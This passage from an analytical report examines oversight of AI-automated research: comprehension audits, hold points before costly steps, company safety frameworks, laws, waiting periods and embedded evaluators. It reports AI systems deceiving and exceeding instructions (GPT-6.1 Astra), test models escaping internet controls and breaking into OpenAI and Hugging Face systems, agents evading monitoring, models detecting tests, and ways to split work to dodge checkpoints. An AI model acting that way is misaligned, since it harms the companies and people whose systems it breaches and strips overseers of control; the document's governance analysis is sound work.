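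In another fictional case, an engineer has discarded an odd test result and cannot justify doing so. The team still passes the audit, because the engineer understands what was done and the auditors treat the decision as an error of scientific judgement. Passing therefore does not mean the research is correct.

Auditors could not question every team, but they would not need to in order to detect a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

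P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% would fail, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.9²²). Solving the formula for *n* and rounding up gives the number of audits for other cases:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

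The formula does not include the amount of work the company produces. A company that became eight times as productive would need no more audits to detect the same failure rate, whereas reviewing every item would take eight times the effort. This is the audits' main advantage when output is growing quickly.

Random audits would still miss most failures. If 100 of a company's 1,000 contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits would find only about two of them. The audits could show that the company had a problem, but not that any particular release was sound. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore also let auditors choose work that was especially important or showed signs of poor review.

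The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, a true failure rate of 10% would look like 5%, and they would need 45 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of finding a failure. Even if the auditors made no mistakes and found no failures in 22 audits, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%.

Nobody has yet piloted these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial at a leading AI company, with two auditors doing 22 audits over about three months. They estimate it would take the auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 per audit, but the company's staff only about 150. The auditors would not have the power to stop work, so the trial could test the questions and grades but not whether a company would accept a costly failed audit.

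If the trial found few gaps, the staff might understand their work, or the auditors might have asked poor questions. To find out which, the auditors could also question capable researchers about a project they had never worked on. If those researchers passed, the audit would be too easy.

### The same pressure across science

Outside AI companies, too, producing ideas has become easier than checking them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with 10 of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

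Google DeepMind also sees a need for new approaches to keep peer review working. If agents propose hypotheses faster than scientists can test them, and write papers faster than reviewers can read them, testing and checking will limit the pace of research.

A longer list of untested hypotheses can be useful, because a scientist with more good ideas can choose better ones to test. The list becomes a problem if people rely on ideas that nobody has tested, or if choosing between them takes up the time that AI saves.

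Limiting how many papers each person can submit to journals would not cap the total, because more people could submit. It would also treat a careful researcher with many good papers more harshly than someone with a few poor ones. An AI company can do better by limiting the amount of unreviewed work directly. If its agents had to pause at 150 unreviewed experiments, they could still run at full speed between reviews but could not build up a backlog of 1,200.

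## Checkpoints tied to costly or irreversible steps

Under a cap on unreviewed experiments, a five-minute test on one processor counts the same as a month-long training run with internet access. An alternative is to require review before any step that would be expensive or hard to undo, regardless of the date or how many experiments came before it. An agent could then run thousands of small tests without a pause, but would have to stop for review before starting the month-long run.

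Such a checkpoint is useful only if a reviewer can see what is about to happen in time to prevent harm, and if the team cannot avoid review by splitting a large step into small ones.

### Hold points in nuclear construction

Once builders pour concrete over steel reinforcing bars, nobody can inspect the bars without breaking the concrete. Nuclear construction therefore uses hold points, where work stops until an inspector checks it and agrees that it may continue. US nuclear regulations require the licence applicant to mark any mandatory hold points in its documents. The inspector may represent the applicant rather than the government. At a witness point, a weaker checkpoint, the builder invites an inspector but may carry on if nobody comes.

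Regulators can also stop the work themselves. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can divide construction into stages and forbid a company to start the next one without its consent. In the United States, a company with a combined licence to build and operate a plant may not load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in the licence. The Commission made that finding for Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia in August 2022, after the company had completed 398 sets of inspections, tests and analyses. Stopping before fuel is loaded is sensible because once a reactor has run, parts of it are radioactive and much harder to repair.

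A hold point in research is more useful for checking the conditions of the work, such as whether the computers are isolated and the emergency stop works, than for checking its conclusions. A nuclear inspector can compare the bars with a drawing, but no equivalent document specifies what an experiment should find.

### Computing power and physical materials

The earliest place for a hold point in AI research is the allocation of a large amount of computing power. A reviewer can see who wants it, how much they want and what they say it is for. The stated purpose is hard to verify, because the same processors can run a harmless test or train a dangerous model. A manager can take back the whole allocation before the work starts, but only the unused part once it has started.

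A per-job limit on computing power is easy to avoid by splitting the work into smaller jobs. Suppose a company reviews every job that needs more than 10,000 processor-hours. A project could run 20 jobs of 9,000 hours each and use 180,000 hours without review. If the limit applied to the project's running total instead, the second job would trigger a review. The company would also have to add up use across projects and models. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, increases in computing power for other models offset most of the drop.

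The requests may also come from AI agents. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers be able to detect agents using large amounts of computing power in unintended ways, such as for an unauthorised training run. It suggests limits on each experiment as one tool for this.

Some risky work would use too little computing power to reach a limit on it. A night of autoresearch takes only about eight processor-hours, and an agent with stolen passwords could do serious damage in the same time. Oversight therefore needs a separate limit on access as well as one on computing power.

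A physical experiment or an order for materials is easier to see. The order lists the material, a supplier has to send it, and someone usually has to receive it. A laboratory can cancel an order before delivery and can often destroy the material later, but it cannot take back a dose that a volunteer has swallowed. A buyer could hide the size of an order by dividing it among suppliers, so the receiving laboratory has to keep its own total. This checkpoint suits automated chemistry or biology, but research on AI itself may never need to order anything.

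### Changes to training

Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Each set of tasks, tools and scoring rules is called an environment. Adding an environment or changing a reward alters the training recipe, so the next model may behave differently.

A reviewer can read a change to the code or data but may not be able to predict what a model will learn from it. Clymer and colleagues also warn that AI agents working on training could insert bugs, or hide dangerous knowledge or goals in large volumes of artificial training data. If a change turns out badly, the developer can return to an earlier saved copy of the model, but this does not remove what the flawed version contributed to other work, such as data that another model has since trained on.

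Anthropic has used a checkpoint at this step. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built an automated monitor. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments stayed paused until staff could review them manually.

A team could still make a large change through 50 edits that each look trivial. The remedy is to compare the current recipe with the last one reviewers approved, instead of with yesterday's version.

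### The start of a large training run

Before a large run begins, reviewers can examine its planned size, its data and the results of smaller runs, but they cannot test the model because it does not exist yet. Stopping at this point wastes only the reserved computing time, while stopping halfway also wastes what the company has already spent on the run. That loss gives managers a reason to continue, just as executives in the escalation experiments continued with failing products.

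OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies, both held work at this step in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In August, OpenAI was also holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reported that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described the same announcement as a pause in releases, a different checkpoint that would not by itself stop the training.

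These delays show that a company can tolerate waiting before a large run. But each company decided for itself when to stop and what would be enough to restart, so the delays are weaker evidence that a company would stop when it did not want to.

A developer could also avoid a limit on the size of a run by splitting a model's training into several runs. Five runs of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would each fall below a limit of 10²⁶ but would total 1.5 × 10²⁶. California's AI law addresses this by adding any later training of the same model to the original run's total.

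### First internal use

Once a model exists, reviewers can test it directly, so they know much more at a checkpoint before its first use inside the company than at one before training. This checkpoint also comes well before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Some models are never released, so a release checkpoint would not apply to them, however much research they did. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the company's review process before internal deployment.

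A company can withdraw a model from its staff within minutes. Finding and replacing the code that the model has already written is harder, and the company cannot recover a stolen copy of the model.

Tests before first use can also miss problems, as OpenAI learned when it had to pause its long-running model in July. It had given only limited access to the model, so there was less to undo. A cautious approval would cover only a few users and permissions at first, and expanding either would require a new decision.

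Without that second decision, a team could easily split the step. It could start with ten testers and add ten more every day until the whole company was using the model, without ever holding a launch. It could also call the first uses "testing" and postpone the review until testing ended. The checkpoint is harder to avoid if it applies to access, so that no model can use a tool or reach another network without approval, whatever people call the activity.

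A 2026 incident shows why testing has to count as a step that needs a checkpoint. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests that July got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI's safeguards for released products did not fully cover these tests.

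Even a perfect decision at release would have come too late to prevent this. A review before first internal use could also have come too late if it relied on the tests for evidence. Developers need to test for dangerous abilities before they can know how much protection a model requires, so they have to assume the model is dangerous until they have the results. The hold point therefore belongs before the test, and reviewers should check the test environment.

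OpenAI has since tightened its rules for training and testing. It monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the work would stop an hour after the concern was flagged. In the incident that Pistillo and colleagues described, the run continued for more than two and a half hours.

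The important change is that staff can now stop the work if they have doubts, without first proving that something is wrong. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, although this varies considerably between tasks. Fast alerts still cannot replace isolation, because an agent may do damage in less than an hour.

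### Release

At release, reviewers can have a finished model, full test results and records of how the model behaved inside the company. No earlier checkpoint offers as much evidence, but by then the company has already taken most of the internal risks. The company can later withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot undo what people have already done with the model. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can keep a copy.

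A company can split this step by releasing a series of modest updates and comparing each one only with the last. It can also expand a "preview" until most customers have access before the official launch.

OpenAI used this checkpoint in September 2026 to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. It confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

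The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercially attractive product shortly before its launch, whereas many of the gates in the product-development studies never stopped anything. The decision is weaker evidence about what would happen next time, because OpenAI set the standard, judged the model against it and could have lowered it, all without needing an outside body to agree. It also came too late to prevent any harm that the model's tendency to exceed its instructions might have caused during training or internal testing.

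### Approving changes in advance

If people had to review every change to a training recipe, the backlog would soon return. The FDA has dealt with a smaller version of this problem in medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA decision before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so each retraining of the device's AI model could require another application.

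Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA guidance asks for three things:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results each new version must achieve
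- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

The FDA reviewer approves a range of changes and a test for them before the manufacturer makes any of the changes, so nobody at the agency has to look at each version. If a new version fails the test, the manufacturer may not introduce it under the plan.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with a plan for future changes to the software, before Congress had written such plans into law. The software gives medical staff instructions for moving the probe when they take ultrasound pictures of an adult's heart. The FDA's regulation for this type of device requires a protocol that specifies how large a change would have to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also set out the measurements, acceptance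 criteria and methods of analysis for testing the changes it covers.

A larger change falls outside the protocol, as does a new version that misses the acceptance criteria. A new purpose would also need a new decision. For example, diagnosing heart disease from the pictures would be a different purpose from helping someone take them, even if the software for both shared much of the same code.

A research team could get the same kind of approval for an automated loop. The plan might let an agent change a small model's design and training settings, using named data on isolated machines, with an evaluation that the agent cannot edit. Internet access, new tools, a much larger model or any change to the evaluation would fall outside the plan and require review. Autoresearch's rules on which files an agent may edit are a crude version of such a plan.

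Small approved changes can add up. Suppose a plan allows each new version to score up to one point lower on a safety test than the version before it. After ten updates, the score could be ten points lower, even though every update passed. If the plan instead compared each version with the one reviewers originally approved, the total drop could not exceed one point.

These plans suit medical devices partly because each device has a narrow job, so a manufacturer can test whether the new version still does it well. A general AI model has no single job, and a change that improves its coding might also improve its hacking. A plan for AI research is therefore safer if it limits what the agent may access than if it tries to specify what the resulting model will be like. The agent could then run experiments freely within those limits, and people could focus on reviewing changes in access and scale.

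### When current rules require an assessment

Companies and governments have chosen different triggers for reviewing an AI model. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the main trigger is what the model can do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, uses both the calendar and a judgement about risk. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both start from the computing power used in training. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

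| Rule | When it requires assessment or safeguards | Internal research use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Before release at the High capability level, and during development at the Critical level | Covered at the Critical level |
| Anthropic's policy | A report every three to six months, with extra analyses for certain more capable or riskier models | Covered if the risks significantly exceed those that Anthropic has already analysed |
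| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A full assessment before a model with systemic risk goes on the market, and lighter tests during development | Uncertain, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | When a large developer decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Covered if the use is extensive |

OpenAI's Critical level has already served as a checkpoint during development. On August 7, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level and was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Pausing on an uncertain result is the right approach for a dangerous ability. A model that reaches the level can still be released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)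 announced on September 3 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and was being released with stronger protections.

An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the decisions. The framework has a clear trigger and named decision-makers, but they all work within the company's own governance.

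Anthropic's policy covers more of what happens before release. If the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At a minimum, its regular reports must cover any internal model that it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. However, the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and the deadline doesn't require the model to stop working in the meantime. The regular reports discuss whether past decisions to deploy such models internally still seem reasonable, so they work more as an audit than as a checkpoint before deployment. Anthropic's separate review before internal deployment may provide that checkpoint.

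The policy's threshold for automated AI research would be hard to apply in time. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a measure of AI progress normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would then grow 81-fold. By the time anyone had measured that, the models would already be far ahead of the last ones reviewers had assessed, so Anthropic also lets itself act when it expects a doubling.

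METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February 2026 judgement on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. External review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.

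Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to halt work in response to an assessment. Under the first version of its policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

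That could be true of a long pause by one company. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, no one stops. The argument also applies less well to short delays for a specific repair, and Anthropic's six-week postponement shows that the company will sometimes accept one. Its current policy does require delays if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

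The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Under the Code of Practice, companies carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market. During development, they run lighter tests at points they choose, which might depend on time, computing power or how many people have access. These points most resemble the checkpoints in this section, but the Act may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

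SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they review risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively themselves. They must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

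No official has to approve the decision. The law also does not define "extensively", so a company that expanded internal use gradually could disagree with the state about when the review was due. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. It also lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California still has to address. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

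Triggers based on computing power and triggers based on ability work better together. A computing trigger is easy to define before training starts, but it will miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities, which an ability trigger can catch only after someone has built and tested the model. OpenAI already uses both. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the California and EU rules, relies on legal computing thresholds that its Preparedness Framework does not use.

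Some proposed rules still don't fully cover testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. The bill would also require them to report certain serious incidents, but only those outside structured testing. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the law, but that incident began in structured testing, so it might not have to be reported.

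### The minimum safeguards proposed in 2025

In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues published some of the first proposals for what companies should have ready before AI automates its own development. The proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. They contain two thresholds, each with two recommendations.

A company reaches the first threshold when going without AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should:

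- thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and how it establishes that they are safe
- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power

The second threshold concerns AI agents that could rapidly reach catastrophic abilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before that point, a company should:

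- quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research
- have strong enough security to prevent people or AI systems from stealing its critical software

Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action. Nobody has to stop when a company crosses one, so the thresholds are deadlines for preparation, not checkpoints.

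The first deadline may have already passed. Anthropic estimated in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but a smaller speedup may be enough. If we guess that laying off half of the researchers would cut output by 35%, because the company would keep its best people and each would have more computing power, then losing AI would hurt more than the layoffs once AI made research more than about 1.5 times as fast (1 / 0.65).

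Progress has also kept to the schedule of Clymer and colleagues, who projected that by early 2027 agents might complete software tasks that take a person a full working week. If the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026 kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach 40 hours about two months later.

Companies and lawmakers have since adopted parts of all four recommendations, though not necessarily because of this proposal. They have made the most progress on detection. OpenAI now requires monitoring across much of its training and testing, and Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents. Anthropic also aims to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for problems. These systems look for many kinds of bad behaviour, but neither company has shown that its systems would reliably catch an agent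 running unauthorised experiments on company computers.

Reporting to governments has improved too. In April 2025, the British and American institutes that tested AI models had no mechanism for tracking those that companies used internally. SB 53 has since created regular summaries, but they go to a California state office every three months, which is slower than the rapid disclosure that Clymer and colleagues wanted. The summaries also don't provide the continuous testing of internal models that Clymer and colleagues suggested, or the new legal powers for governments to intervene quickly.

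Both companies have strengthened security, mainly by isolating their research systems better after the incidents of 2026. According to Anthropic's policy, protecting a model able to automate AI research would probably require security strong enough to resist nearly all of the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic recommends this level of security for the industry but promises only to do ambitious research towards it. Clymer and colleagues expected such security to take years of work, so a company that started only after crossing the second threshold would be too late.

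The least visible progress has been on the recommendation that developers understand the work. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand how they build their models, not only know the facts about it, and not to rely on AI systems to judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Logs and monitors can help people understand the research, but a company can have both while its staff understand less of it each month. Comprehension audits would directly test how well staff understand the research.

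## Waiting periods and evaluators inside companies

A new AI model can start helping to build its successor as soon as its own training ends. This step is easy to miss because nobody has to launch a product or place an order first. A company can create a pause by waiting a fixed time before using each new model in its research. It can also let outside evaluators work alongside its staff and watch the research as it happens. Anthropic began trying both measures in autumn 2026.

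### The waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a US law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace AI development. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors. Amodei sees it as a matter of degree. AI models have helped with small tasks such as filtering training data for years, while a future model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between these two cases.

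Lifland (2026) quotes the main terms in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. If a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, were significantly more capable than earlier ones, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter waiting period. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes the commitment. For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei says this prevents a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives people more time to study the new one.

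The rule restricts only one use of one model. The new model can still do safety research or other work during the 14 days, and staff can keep developing its successor with older models. The line between safety research and capability research may also be hard to enforce, since better software for running experiments helps with both.

The announcement came as Anthropic's research was speeding up. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In August, it had put the speedup at less than double. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

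Others had proposed a much longer wait. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for a US law:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power for other uses, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes
- a ban on using any model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended
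- a limit on the risk each company may create, which outside assessors would estimate

The group, which forecasts AI progress, would start with the simplest option and choose only one of the middle two. Under the nine-month rule, the public would probably have a model before its developer could use it for AI research, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

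### How much time a wait buys

Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 120 days, and each wait delays the next model by its full length. The number of models a year is then:

models per year = 365 / (120 + wait in days)

The second column of the table uses this formula. The third column assumes instead that a new model still arrives every 120 days and shows how much of that time the company can use its newest model for capability research.

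| Wait | Models per year if every wait adds its full length | Time with the newest model if the schedule holds | Weekdays for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 100% | 0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 88% | 10 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 50% | About 43 |
| 75 days | 1.9 | 38% | About 54 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 25% | About 64 |
| 9 months | 0.9 | 0% | About 193 |

By the formula, Anthropic's wait would cut the number of models by about 10%, and a 75-day wait would cut it by 38%. These are upper limits on the slowdown, because the formula leaves out the work that people and older models keep doing during the wait. With a 14-day wait, researchers would have to use the previous model for only 14 days in every 120, and that model might be only slightly worse.

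Researchers have tried to allow for this in two analyses. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
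| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The similar results don't independently confirm each other, because both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland's figures are the middle of a wide range, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. Still, the estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei (2026) had hoped to gain by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued in September that this extra time before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for safety research.

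In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) objects that a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during any of the waits. Even then, the total delay is only 84 days (6 × 14). He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

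Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Häggström is right that the experiment gains little time, and the other estimates are lower than his. Lifland would also prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, but sees value in practising the technique.

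A fixed wait also has more effect when models arrive faster. If a company finished a model every 30 days, adding a full 14-day wait to each would cut the number per year from 12.2 to 8.3, a reduction of 32% rather than 10%. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of its own nine-month rule, because a delay matters most when progress is rapid. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly also have less reason to object, since they expect the rule to have little effect.

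The same modelling suggests that delaying one training run achieves much less. Amodei called the postponement of Anthropic's next training run until January "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. Lifland estimates that it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The rest of the research continued, but the postponement freed staff for security work, and Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

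### What reviewers can do in 14 days

Anthropic's 14-day wait contains ten weekdays. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its 2025 release and spent three weeks actively evaluating it. Anthropic's wait is therefore about half as long as a normal evaluation, while a 60-day wait would leave time for a full evaluation and some repairs.

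Reviewers could still do useful work in two weeks if they prepared the tests beforehand. They could check for known dangerous abilities, repeat tests that earlier models had failed, and study how the model behaved during training. Two auditors working full time could also complete about three comprehension audits, at 45 hours each. But a week-long test of many agents working together would use half of the wait, leaving little time to repeat it after a surprising result.

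Evaluators could gain time by testing versions of the model that the company saves during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash of each version, a short code that identifies its exact contents. For a minimum period after that, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

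The hash would stop a company from testing one version and then using another, or from pretending that a wait had started earlier than it did. The ban on all internal use except testing would also be easier to check than Anthropic's rule, because auditors would not have to judge the purpose of each task. But it would delay useful work unrelated to building more capable models. The design allows an exception in emergencies, such as when a company needs a corrected model to counter one that is already causing harm.

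To stop a company from splitting a large improvement into small ones, the design compares each version with the last model that completed a wait. Training can continue during a wait, partly because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Under Anthropic's rule as Amodei stated it, a model can join capability research on day 15 even if nobody has studied it, because the waiting period has no criteria that the model must meet. Anthropic can decide to keep a model out for longer, and it has a separate review before internal deployment. The FDA's 30-day drug review also lets work begin by default, but an official has the power to object.

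A wait that ends automatically is a delay rather than a checkpoint, because the company can then use the model even if reviewers have not finished testing it. The wait can still prevent the fastest form of self-improvement and give people a chance to notice something wrong. Anthropic's postponed training run comes closer to a checkpoint because, as The Straits Times reported, the company will wait beyond January if its progress on safety and security falls short. However, Anthropic will judge that progress itself.

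Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a model's release, or its training or use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The decision would follow a defined procedure, to prevent secret or arbitrary judgements. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over the decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. If the 60 to 90 days ended with such a decision, an official would have much longer to make it than the FDA has before a first human trial.

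### Evaluators with employee-like access

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a developer should start checking for dangers well before release, because thieves could steal a powerful model even if nobody was using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Testing a finished model cannot reveal gaps in those procedures. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may be misleading.

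On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

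According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators inside the company can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and speak directly to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic still decides whether to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Evaluators can influence that decision by raising a concern with managers or publishing it, but work continues unless the company acts.

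Six people cannot inspect everything. If they only read the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag each week, each would have more than 16,000. They will be more useful if they examine how staff choose and review transcripts and test whether those methods work.

The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard does not exclude evaluators who have friends at the company or hope to work there.

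A different concern is that Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI, may want to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled system for paying them.

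METR has described deep but temporary outside access at OpenAI. Over three weeks, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, tested the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, but it has since extended its monitoring to them, so outsiders can help improve safety without the power to stop work. But a three-week test cannot show whether the monitoring still works after the testers leave.

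### What METR's review revealed

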